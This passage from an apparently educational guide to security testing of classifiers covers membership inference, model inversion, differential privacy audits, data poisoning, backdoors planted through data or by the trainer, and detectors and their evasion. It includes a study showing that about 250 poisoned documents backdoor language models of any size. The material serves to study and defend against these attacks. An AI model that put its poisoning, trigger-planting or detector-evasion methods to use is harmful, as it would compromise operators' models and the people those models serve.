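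Classifier tests can go wrong in the same way. Zarifzadeh and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and took the non-members from a different collection. The plain loss threshold performs poorly in a fair test, but here it separated the groups well on average because the classifiers were less confident about the unfamiliar pictures. The fraud company could easily make this mistake by using last month's payments, which it trained on, as members and this month's as non-members. The test would then partly measure how shopping habits had changed.

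The remedy is to set aside non-members at random before training. As a check, the tester can train a program to separate members from non-members using the records but not the classifier's answers. If the program does better than chance, the groups differ in some way other than membership, and the tester has to draw them again.

### Hidden attributes and model inversion

Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014, using a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. To infer a patient's genetic variant, they took the patient's age, other basic facts and actual dose, tried each possible variant in the model, and chose the one that best explained the dose, allowing for how common each variant was.

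For example, suppose a fraudster has copied the invented company's logistic model and sees the score of someone else's payment, along with every feature except the amount. The score is 0.88, so the sum w·x + b is 2.0. The known features and the constant contribute 0.8, which leaves 1.2 for the amount. Its weight is 0.3 per hundred dollars, so the payment was for $400.

This calculation works equally well for a payment that was never in the training data, so the secret it exposes leaks through the score and not through the training data. The same objection applies to the warfarin attack, because the link between genes and dose holds for patients in general. A tester should therefore run an attribute inference attack on both members and comparable non-members, since only the difference in success measures what the training data have leaked.

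In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues used an attack called model inversion on face recognition. They started with a person's name and changed an image's pixels step by step to raise the classifier's score for that name. The result was a blurred but often recognisable face. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), written for lawyers, describes the attack as reconstructing part of the private training data. Carlini and colleagues more cautiously describe inversion as recovering aggregate details of a class rather than individual training examples.

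Model inversion is better described as recovering a typical member of a class than as recovering a training record, but how well this protects people's privacy depends on the classes. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so a typical member looks like that person, but the class "fraud" contains thousands of people's payments, and a typical fraud identifies none of them. With a logistic model, the search pushes every feature to whichever end of its range raises the score, so it produces an extreme payment that probably nobody has made, rather than a typical one. A tester who wants to claim that inversion recovered a real record should compare the result with the nearest training record and the nearest record held back from training. If the result is equally close to both, the attack has found only what such records have in common.

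### Reconstructing a record exactly

An attacker who already has nearly all of the training data can do much more. Suppose somebody knows 99,999 of the company's 100,000 payments and has copied the logistic model exactly. Training stops where the average penalty is lowest, and at that point two sums over all the payments are zero: the sum of the errors p − y, where y is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest payment, and the sum of the errors multiplied by the features. The known payments therefore determine what the missing one must contribute:

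r = −Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)

v = −Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

x = v / r

The sums run over the 99,999 known payments. The missing payment has the error r, which is negative if it was a fraud, and dividing v by r gives all 20 of its features. The method requires very precise scores, a training run that reached the exact minimum, and knowledge of all the other records, which hardly anyone will ever have. But it shows that a model with too few parameters to leak much to an ordinary outsider can still reveal a complete record to someone with enough background knowledge. A defence meant to work against every attacker must therefore work against one who knows all the other records.

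### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a defence by making training random. Take any two training sets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. A training program is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

P(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the record) + δ

The number δ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails, and operators usually set it below one divided by the number of records. Now let S contain every classifier that would lead a particular attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate and the one on the right the false-positive rate:

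TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, the true-positive rate is at most 0.27% for ε = 1, 0.74% for ε = 2 and 5.5% for ε = 4. For ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. Swapping "member" and "non-member" in the argument lowers the limit for ε = 8, but only to 99.97%. In the example with 10,000 candidates, an attacker could expect at most 0.27 hits alongside about 10 false alarms if the classifier was trained with ε = 1.

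The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD. In each training step, the program computes how each record would change the parameters, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. Each record's contribution is then no larger than the fixed size, and the noise hides contributions of that size.

The guarantee covers one record, but a person may have several, which operators sometimes forget. If a customer made ten of the payments, ε = 1 per payment amounts to ε = 10 for the customer, which gives the customer no useful protection at these false-positive rates. The company should count all of a customer's payments as one record. Differential privacy also doesn't hide general patterns. It won't stop anyone from inferring a gene from a warfarin dose if the link holds across the population, or from learning that most of the training payments came from one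 country.

### What the guarantee costs

The noise makes classifiers less accurate. De and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no outside data, then a record for private training. The ordinary classifiers that Jebreel and Sánchez trained from scratch reached about 94%. The operator would lose about 13 percentage points of accuracy for a value of ε that doesn't limit the attack in the example.

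Starting from a network trained on other data makes the accuracy loss much smaller. After pre-training on a huge separate collection of images, De and colleagues reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet with ε = 0.5 and 86.7% with ε = 8. The guarantee doesn't cover the pre-training images, so this method is suitable only if those images don't need protection. Small models also lose less accuracy. The fraud company's 21 weights, each estimated from 100,000 payments, would need little noise compared with their size.

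In simulated clinical trials, Fredrikson and colleagues found that values of ε low enough to stop their attack on the warfarin model would have reduced its accuracy enough to expose patients to a higher risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

Jebreel and Sánchez regard only ε ≤ 1 as a meaningful guarantee, and they favour ordinary measures against overfitting, which had no drawbacks in their tests. That is sensible advice for a fraud filter with little sensitive data, but these measures don't guarantee protection for the most exposed record or against future attacks. An operator whose training data would reveal that someone has a particular disease has a much better reason to accept the drawbacks of a formal guarantee.

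### Auditing a private classifier

Testers can also use the bound to calculate a minimum ε from an attack's results, which they call an audit. If an attack achieves 5% true positives at 0.1% false positives, then ε must be at least ln(0.05 / 0.001), or 3.9, ignoring δ and sampling error. By the same formula, LiRA's results on the three groups of CIFAR-10 classifiers imply an ε of at least 4.6, 3.3 and 1.7. A better attack or a more unusual record could raise the last figure, so the third group may be less safe than a classifier trained with a guaranteed ε of 1.7.

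Audits usually find less leakage than the guarantee allows. Nasr and colleagues (2021) showed that this is largely because real attackers are weaker than the guarantee assumes. When they let an attacker choose the data set and watch every training step, the measured leakage came close to the bound. An operator who relies on the gap is therefore assuming that attackers will have less knowledge of the data and training.

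If an audit finds more leakage than the guarantee allows, the program contains a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues (2022) audited an open-source program for private training and showed, with near certainty, that it did not provide the claimed protection. Small errors in how a program limits or adds noise to each record's contribution don't cause a crash or lower accuracy, so an operator is unlikely to notice them without an audit.

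Older audits trained the classifier many times, which is impractical for a large model. Newer ones insert many test records, called canaries, into a single training run and try to tell them from similar records left out. Without shadow models, which are similar classifiers trained for comparison, the tester doesn't know how easy each canary would be to classify if it had been left out of training. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) estimate this by querying the classifier on pictures that resemble the canary, taken from held-out data or produced by an image generator. They use those scores in place of scores from shadow models trained without the canary.

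The neighbours have to be similar to the canaries, but not too similar. When the generator changed a canary only slightly, the classifier scored the new picture much as it scored a training record, which hid the difference the test measures. An operator who has saved an early version of the classifier, from before it closely fitted individual records, can reduce this problem by scoring the neighbours on that version. Rita and colleagues found that their method clearly outperformed the standard single-run audit and came much closer to matching attacks that use shadow models.

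Rita and colleagues gave all their canaries wrong labels, because a classifier can reproduce a wrong label only by fitting that specific record. Results on such canaries describe the most exposed records and overstate the risk to an ordinary customer. One run with 500 canaries, half of them left out of training, is too small to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce only 0.25 false alarms on average. The team repeated the experiment on 64 classifiers, which gave about 16,000 tests on non-members and 16 expected false alarms. An operator who can train only once needs thousands of canaries to measure a rate that low, and has to accept whatever damage the wrong labels do to the classifier.

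## Testing whether outsiders can change what a classifier learns

An auditor who plants canaries with wrong labels changes the classifier slightly, and outsiders can plant records too. The fraud company takes its labels from customer disputes, so anyone with a bank card can add a training example and choose its label. To measure the possible harm, a tester trains one copy of the classifier with planted records and another without them, then compares the two. Published attacks have used anything from a single record to a fifth of the training data, depending on what the attacker wanted the classifier to get wrong.

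### How planted records move the minimum

Poisoning usually leaves the training objective as the operator wrote it. The planted records change the data over which the program averages the penalty, so different parameters now give the lowest average. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as a problem with two levels:

choose P to maximise H(θ_P)

where θ_P minimises L(D ∪ P; θ)

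D is the honest training data, P the planted records and L the training objective. H is the harm, such as the average error on new records or the error on one payment that the attacker wants to get through. The second line is the operator's ordinary training run. Testing every possible P would require a training run for each, so many attackers calculate how θ_P shifts when one planted record changes slightly, then change the record in the direction that increases H.

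Suppose a classifier uses one feature, which averages 0 in the harmless training records and 10 in the malicious ones. It sets its threshold at the midpoint, 5, and flags everything above that. If an attacker has planted 100 of the 1,000 records labelled harmless, all with a value of 20, and the other 900 average 0, the harmless average rises to 2 and the threshold moves to 6. Malicious inputs between 5 and 6 now pass, although the program still sets the threshold at the midpoint. With 200 planted records among the 1,000, the threshold would move to 7.

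Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that if the objective is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, small doses of poison generally shift the parameters in proportion to the poisoned share of the data, and the error on clean data grows with the square of that share. A tenth of a dangerous dose then does about a hundredth of the damage, which is easy to overlook. In the language models they trained, the damage grew with a non-integer power of the share, so the square is only a rough guide.

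A supplier or insider who controls the training program doesn't need to plant records. Suppose an employee of the fraud company edits the objective so that each missed fraud counts a tenth as much as before. If the model fits the data well, its weights stay about the same and its constant falls by ln 10, or 2.3. A fraudulent payment that used to score 0.88 now scores 0.42 and passes, although every record and label is genuine. Someone with access to the finished classifier could also overwrite its parameters. Inspecting the data would not reveal either change. Comparing the training code with the approved version reveals the edited objective, and repeating the training run and comparing the results can reveal overwritten parameters. Kiribuchi and colleagues list data poisoning and model poisoning as separate attacks, and a test plan should list them separately too.

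### Flipped labels and general damage

The simplest attack gives ordinary records the wrong label. The attacker needs some influence over the labels but no knowledge of the model. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a test on a small quantum classifier trained to recognise network attacks. Relabelling 5% or 10% of the 1,134 attack records as harmless had no measurable effect, and the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. When 15% (170 records) were relabelled, it missed 38.7% of the test attacks. The exact share at which detection drops is uncertain, because accuracy varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. A test that stopped at 10% would have found no weakness, so testers should keep raising the share of wrong labels until the classifier fails,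 and repeat each level with several random seeds.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker can do general damage even when somebody else labels every record correctly. The target, SpamBayes, scored each word by how often it had appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sent emails containing an entire English dictionary, which the victim correctly labelled as spam. After the next retraining, the filter treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and hid so much legitimate mail that the user had good reason to switch it off. The attacker needed to know only the victim's language, and 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training messages, were enough.

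That 1% is misleading, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, because the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other mail together. SpamBayes learned from words, so the attacker controlled most of the training data when measured by word count.

A carefully chosen record can do much more harm than a random one. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. They mislabelled one handwritten digit and altered its pixels step by step to increase the classifier's error. Adding this single image to 100 untampered digits raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20% in the runs they showed. The mislabelled digit raised the error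 far less before they altered its pixels. But the attacker had to know the learning method and all the training data, and 100 examples are very few for a classifier with 784 features.

Jagielski and colleagues made the best-known estimate of what such damage could do in practice. They poisoned a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, the anticoagulant from the model inversion study. When they controlled 20% of the training data, the median change in dose was 139%, and a tenth of patients' doses changed by at least 359%. When they controlled 8%, the median change was 75%. The model predicts a number rather than a class, but adding a threshold would turn it into a classifier with the same weakness.

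These results are probably close to a worst case, because the researchers trained a model with 167 features on only about 470 real patients, or roughly three per parameter. The fraud company has nearly 5,000 payments per parameter. But Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, did noticeable harm to warfarin models with only 2% of the data. Their attacker had similar data but didn't even know what type of model the hospital used, and just moved doses to the opposite extreme. The share of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the right one fell by about a fifth. The 59 contributors to the real data set supplied an average of 1.7% each, so a single dishonest contributor could plausibly have done this.

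### Targeted errors with correct labels

An attacker can cause one particular mistake while leaving the rest of the classifier's behaviour almost unchanged. In a second attack by Nelson and colleagues, a contractor wants the victim's filter to hide a rival's bid. The contractor sends the victim spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival's products and staff, and the victim again correctly labels every attack email as spam. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target email, sending 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

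Because the labels are correct, such attacks survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label, as *SAGE* (2026) points out. Müller and colleagues describe an image attack in which the attacker supplies pictures but does not control their labels. One altered picture was enough for the attack to succeed when the operator built the classifier on an existing network.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that mirroring the target image, as a stand-in for the small differences between photographs, considerably weakened some of these image attacks. This weakness matters much less for fraud, because nobody can predict a camera's next picture exactly, but a fraudster chooses the final payment and can repeat it exactly. He could first make similar payments with his own card and never dispute them. The company would correctly label them as honest, and training on them would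 lead its classifier to pass the fraud that resembles them.

### Backdoors in the data

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road sign classifier to classify stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a yellow sticky note. They planted this backdoor by adding images with the note and the wrong label to the training set. Accuracy on images without the note fell by less than one percentage point, so a user who tested the classifier on such images would have accepted it. After they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the backdoor still lowered accuracy by 25% on average when the note was present.

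Simple classifiers can also have backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors in logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest (a collection of decision trees). Label flipping reduced overall accuracy, while the backdoors left it mostly unchanged.

A backdoor needs fewer poisoned records if its trigger is stronger, and so more conspicuous. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out this trade-off exactly for a simplified model. In a linear classifier, an attacker who plants a hundredth as many records needs a trigger ten times as strong. In a model that learns its own features, as neural networks do, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. In both kinds, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to the square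 of the poisoned share, so poisoning 1% of the records causes almost no loss. Experiments on three image collections also showed that networks which learned features needed weaker triggers. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network therefore probably makes backdoors easier to plant.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

A supplier that a bank pays to train its loan classifier can be a more powerful attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical supplier that later sells rejected applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The supplier tells them which insignificant digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank's classifier approves the loan.

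One of their constructions works on any classifier. The supplier adds a component that checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if they do. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the classifier can't find an input on which it differs from the honest version. Another construction, for a particular family of models, can't be detected even by someone who inspects all the parameters and training data. The supplier runs the prescribed training program on the genuine data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from.

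According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, outsiders who can only plant mislabelled records can't teach a classifier a secret rule for recognising a trigger if that rule is too hard to recover from labelled examples. In Kaneko's proof, the training program learns the rule from the labels of the planted examples, so running the same program on an equal number of labelled examples would also recover it. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agree with the proof.

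The proof is sound, but it assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs with and without the trigger, which the model itself doesn't provide. It also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the planted inputs rather than only their labels. The result is most useful after an incident, when an operator who has kept the suspicious inputs may be able to work out the whole trigger rule from them, unless the trainer planted the trigger.

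### Mapping where records come in

Before choosing attacks, a tester should list every way someone outside the training team can influence the data or the model. The table lists these for a company that is like the invented one but also buys data and models.

| Entry point | Who can use it | Who sets the label | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed payments | Any cardholder | The cardholder | Disputes per card, shop and device |
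| Undisputed payments | Any cardholder | Nobody: the company assumes "honest" | Share of new records from new accounts |
| Scraped or bought data | Whoever controls the source today | The source or supplier | Files that have changed since the company listed them |
| Labels from another classifier | Anyone who can fool that classifier | The other classifier | Disagreement with human reviewers |
| Downloaded or outsourced model | Its trainer | The trainer | Whether anyone can repeat the training run |

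The classifier is most vulnerable to manipulation through disputes, because frauds are rare. Suppose the monthly update uses 10,000 recent payments, of which 100 are frauds. Someone who makes 100 honest payments and disputes them all controls about 1% of the data but half of the payments labelled as fraud. If these payments resemble a competitor's typical sales, the retrained classifier may start blocking the competitor's customers. The mistake can persist because blocked payments never go through, so they never enter the training data as honest ones.

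Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many reports were sent or how far, if at all, the filter moved, so the case is evidence that attackers were motivated and persistent, but not that they succeeded. He also warns that attackers will use any feedback mechanism against legitimate users, for instance to damage a competitor or take revenge.

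A classifier trained on another classifier's labels also learns its mistakes. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) simulates this for antivirus software. Malicious files that evade one classifier enter the next one's training data labelled "harmless". An attacker whose altered file evades the first classifier therefore poisons the second one's training data without further effort. In a test, the share of planted files with the wrong label should match how often such files actually fool the labelling classifier, because correctly labelled files may strengthen the new classifier.

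Scraped data is vulnerable to tampering because large image collections are often lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and serve different pictures from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million images, in this way for about $60.

### Whether the share or the number matters

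Most of the older studies give the amount of poison as a percentage, which suggests that collecting more honest data dilutes it. This is true of poison that causes general damage. In the midpoint example, 100 planted records among 1,000 move the threshold by 1, but among 100,000 they move it by only 0.01.

Planting a backdoor in a language model can take a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models,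 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the team continued training an existing model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply to classifiers, but part of the likely explanation for it does. Honest records don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the planted rule, however many there are. Suppose that one of the fraud company's 20 features is an optional field that honest merchants always leave at zero. The field's weight affects a record's score only when the field isn't zero, so the planted records alone determine that weight, and adding a million honest payments wouldn't change it. Many training programs also penalise large weights, however, and the planted records' share of the data then matters again because a few planted records have to outweigh that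 penalty.

Evidence from classifiers is mixed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and found no consistent trend in success across attacks. Neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples predicted success on its own. *Checkerboard* (2026), which tests backdoors whose poisoned images keep their correct labels, used 20 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 and 20 in a set of 162,770. It used 520 in a set of 129,395 larger images, where they made up 40% of the target class. The researchers chose these amounts and did not prove they were minimums, but they show how much the task can matter.

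Seddik and Seddik's theory is somewhere in between. If the clean data grows 20-fold and the number of planted records stays the same, the trigger must be about twice as strong in a network that learns features, and 4.5 times as strong in a linear model. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) cites a proof that an attacker who already has a reasonable chance of success can raise that chance by replacing roughly √N of N records. That is about 300 records in 100,000 and 3,000 in 10 million, which is a smaller share of the larger dataset.

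Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and did not check whether their backdoors survive the safety training that companies apply before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Classifiers are also usually trained on the same data many times, whereas language models are trained on most documents once or a few times, and nobody has established how this changes the number of planted records needed. A tester should therefore measure that number using the operator's own training program and training sets of at least two sizes. The report should give the number of planted records and their share of the whole training set, of the class and of the latest update.

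### Checking sources and limiting contributors

An operator who records where each training example came from and who labelled it can later remove a suspect source and retrain the classifier. But a web address may not reliably identify a source, because it stays the same when someone else buys an expired domain. To detect files that a new owner has changed, the operator can store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when first listing it and reject files that no longer match. The tester can check this defence by changing a few listed files and seeing whether the pipeline accepts them. Fingerprints don't help if the attacker planted the file before the operator listed it.

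Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to users who report a lot. Attackers respond by buying accounts on what he describes as an active black market. A test that uses only one account will miss this attack, which appears as many contributors who each stay just below the limit and send similar records.

### Removing suspicious records

Outlier removal works well against careless attackers. In the midpoint example, the planted records at 20 are far from the other harmless ones. Using medians instead of averages would solve most of the problem. If the genuine harmless records follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the 100 planted records move the median to only 0.28 and the threshold to 5.14.

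Careful attackers plant records that resemble legitimate ones. Jagielski and colleagues found that three established methods for resisting outliers often failed against their optimised attack. One of them, Huber regression, more than tripled the poisoned model's error on house prices. The same method prevented almost all the damage from the cruder attack by Müller and colleagues. A defence that passes a test with random or extreme records may therefore still fail against a careful attacker.

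Jagielski and colleagues' own defence, TRIM, fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model on those and repeats until the selection stops changing. It kept the error within 1% of the clean model's. But the number of records to discard has to be set in advance. Müller and colleagues showed that too low an estimate leaves poison in the data, while too high an estimate removes honest records and makes the model worse. They proposed searching for the right number automatically. For the fraud company, the first honest records discarded would be unusual payments, such as those of customers abroad. Too high an estimate would therefore cause more false alarms for these customers, an increase that the overall error rate may hide.

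Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each email and rejected emails that did too much harm. This caught every dictionary email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't distinguish the emails aimed at a rival's bid from ordinary ones, because they harmed the filtering of a future message that wasn't in the test data. Any defence that measures harm on a fixed set of examples will likewise miss harm that affects only other examples.

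### Limits that hold for every attack

Some defences are proven to withstand a certain amount of poisoned data. One common method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small classifier on each and takes a vote. Suppose the fraud company divides its 100,000 payments into 101 parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the payment itself. Each planted payment then enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 80 of the small classifiers flag a payment and 21 pass it, 29 planted records can't reverse the result, however cleverly the attacker chose them, because at worst the vote becomes 51 to 50.

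The guarantee does depend on the number of planted records, and 29 records are only 0.029% of the data. Someone with 30 bank cards could exceed the limit. Each small classifier also learns from only about 990 payments, including perhaps ten frauds, which will reduce accuracy. The tester should compare the guaranteed number with the number of records an attacker could realistically plant between two retrainings. If the attacker could plant more than the guaranteed number, the guarantee is still true but doesn't rule out a successful attack.

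Another weakness of TRIM's proof is that it assumes the program finds the best possible selection of records, which it may not. Under that assumption, the error on clean data is at most roughly 1.25 times that of the best clean model when up to 20% of the data is poisoned. A bound on average error also doesn't rule out a backdoor that affects ten payments. Neither proof covers a supplier who tampers with the training program itself.

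### Searching for backdoors

Detectors for poisoned records look for examples that the trained network treats differently from the rest of their class. They often work only on the attacks their designers had in mind. *RPP* (2026) reports tests in which five established detectors found between 86% and 98% of the poisoned images in a BadNets attack, but only 2% to 22% in Narcissus, a backdoor attack whose poisoned images have correct labels.

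Results for the same detector can also differ widely between studies. *RPP* reports that a detector called CT has a detection rate of 86.7% against an attack called Adap-Blend. In *SCR* (2026), CT found none of that attack's poisoned images when they made up 1% of the data. *SCR*'s own detector found more than 98% of the poisoned images in each of ten attacks, but it also wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 5.9% of clean images. Even a rate near the low end of that range is a burden. Against BadNets, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the detector would catch 491 of them and also flag about 505 clean images. Tests of these detectors, like tests of defences against copying and evasion, should use an attacker who knows the detector and designs the trigger to avoid it.

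Other detectors examine the finished model. They search for a small change that moves almost any input into one class, because such a change may be the trigger. The search needs enough example inputs. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructed triggers for backdoored image models. These triggers worked on 95% of images when the search used 1,000 images, 89% when it used 500 and 60% when it used 100. On one of the ten data sets, the figure with 100 images was 1%. A search that finds nothing may therefore have used too few examples. The tester can check by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model and running the detector on it. If the detector misses the planted trigger, its failure to find one in the original is not evidence that the original is clean.

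No efficient search will find the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, so a buyer has to limit what the supplier can do. If the buyer specifies the training program and supplies the random numbers, the supplier can in principle prove that it ran the program correctly, though such proofs require far more computation than the training itself. The proofs don't help a buyer who also relies on the supplier to design the program. The signature backdoor can survive further training by the buyer, so the buyer can't rely on that instead. Adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the trigger is and the supplier hasn't prepared for the noise.

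### Holding back a retrained classifier

Before switching to a retrained classifier, the fraud company can run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their outputs, as Bursztein recommends. He also recommends keeping a "golden" set of known attacks and normal cases that every new version must classify correctly before launch. Both checks catch broad damage, including most attempts to shift the boundary with mass reports. The golden set must come from outside the feedback channel, or the attacker can poison it too.

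An attacker who changes the classifier gradually can pass a check that compares each update only with last month's version. In the midpoint example, suppose the operator rejects any update that moves the threshold by more than 0.3. The attacker plants 25 records at 20 in the first month, 50 such records in the second and so on, moving the threshold by 0.25 each month. After eight months the threshold is at 7, and the operator has not rejected any update. Researchers call this a boiling frog attack. Comparing each new version with an old, trusted one as well would have revealed the attack in the second month, when the total shift reached 0.5. But honest behaviour also changes over time, so the operator has to find out why the versions differ before blaming an attacker.

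All these comparisons can miss targeted errors and backdoors, because ordinary traffic and the golden set are unlikely to contain the target or the trigger. The company usually notices the failure only when the attacker uses it, for instance through a cluster of disputed payments that the previous version would have flagged. If the company has kept its old versions and each month's training data, it can restore an earlier classifier within minutes and then search for the records responsible.

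While an update is delayed, the old classifier keeps missing new kinds of fraud. An attacker who learns what triggers the alarm could also trigger it every month to prevent updates. The company therefore needs a way to retrain the classifier without data from the suspect source, such as by using disputes that its staff have investigated. The tester should rehearse this before an attack and record how long it takes and how much fraud the company misses in the meantime.

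## Deciding what to fix first when defences conflict

When the fraud company delays an update to look for planted records, it guards against poisoning but keeps its old classifier in service, so anyone who has copied that classifier can go on using the copy. One attack can also make another easier, so an operator who tests each attack and defence separately may fix the wrong thing first.

### Attacks that help one another

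A copy of a model can help an attacker find out whether a record was in the training data, in a way that depends on how faithful the copy is. An exact copy of the logistic model returns the original's score for every payment, so a merchant can run any query-based test on it in private. A learned copy of a neural network usually can't replace the original in this way, because it wasn't trained on the original's records and may not reproduce the higher scores that training gives them. Du and colleagues' imitative attack exploits this difference. Suppose the original gives a payment log-odds of 2.8 for the correct label and the copy gives it 1.0. The gap suggests that the company trained on the payment, and the attacker needed to query the original only once about that payment to find it.

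A copy saves even more queries in model inversion, which proceeds in many small steps. With access only to the original, the attacker needs about 21 queries per step to learn how each of 20 features affects the score, so a search of 1,000 steps takes about 21,000 queries. Running the same search on the copy sends no queries to the company.

An attacker who plants records in a classifier's training data can make it easier to tell whether other people's records are in it. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) planted mislabelled copies of 250 random CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran LiRA, the likelihood-ratio test for membership, comparing the target classifier with others trained on the same planted copies. Planting eight copies of each photograph raised the share of members they found from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of an attacker's candidates are members,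 that raises precision from 41% to 86%.

The attack is easiest to follow on a classifier that takes a vote among the five training records nearest to an input. The attacker plants four copies of the target record, two with the right label and two with the wrong one, and a fifth, slightly altered record with the wrong label. If the target is in the training data, the five nearest records are the target and its four copies, and the right label wins by three to two. Otherwise the altered record gets the fifth vote and the wrong label wins, so the classifier's answer reveals with certainty whether the target is in the training data.

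Planted labels have a similar but less clear-cut effect on neural networks. One network was at least 99.98% confident that a picture showed a ship, whether or not it had trained on it. After the team planted 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if it had trained on the original and at most 2.4% if it hadn't. Correctly labelled copies would have made the network confident in both cases and hidden the difference.

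This attack does the most harm to people who seemed safe. For the 5% of photographs that LiRA had found hardest to detect, four planted copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. An operator who protects only unusual records is therefore assuming that nobody will plant copies. With 16 copies, a simple threshold on the classifier's confidence worked nearly as well as LiRA, so the attacker did not need to train other models for comparison. The attack still worked well when the attacker knew only a similar picture, not the exact one.

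An attacker could try this on the fraud company by making eight payments that resemble a customer's honest payment and disputing them all. The attack would probably fail against the logistic model, because eight payments among 100,000 barely change its 21 parameters. It is still a reason for caution if the company switches to a large neural network.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a defence that caps the penalty any one record can contribute. A moderate cap removed most of the benefit of poisoning but left the ordinary attack almost as effective as before. A very tight cap reduced the ordinary attack to near chance, but poisoning could still triple its success. The tight cap also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Differential privacy protects more firmly because its guarantee covers any training set, including one with planted records.

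### What adversarial training does to privacy and copying

Song, Shokri and Mittal report in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that all six methods they tested for training classifiers to resist altered inputs made membership inference easier. A robust classifier has to give the right answer for a training record and for everything close to it, so each record has more influence on the decision boundary. The amount of leakage depended on the size of the changes used in training and on the model's capacity. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023) that later theoretical work shows more training data reduces this leakage.

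The evidence that adversarial training also makes copying easier is much weaker. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring how a defence against one attack affects other attacks. They copied adversarially trained classifiers on four data sets and concluded that the defence often raises a copy's fidelity. But they compared stronger with weaker adversarial training and gave no figure for an undefended classifier in that experiment. Their experiment on removing outliers includes undefended classifiers, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how often the copy agreed with its target.

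| Data | No defence | Weakest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| LFW (faces) | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

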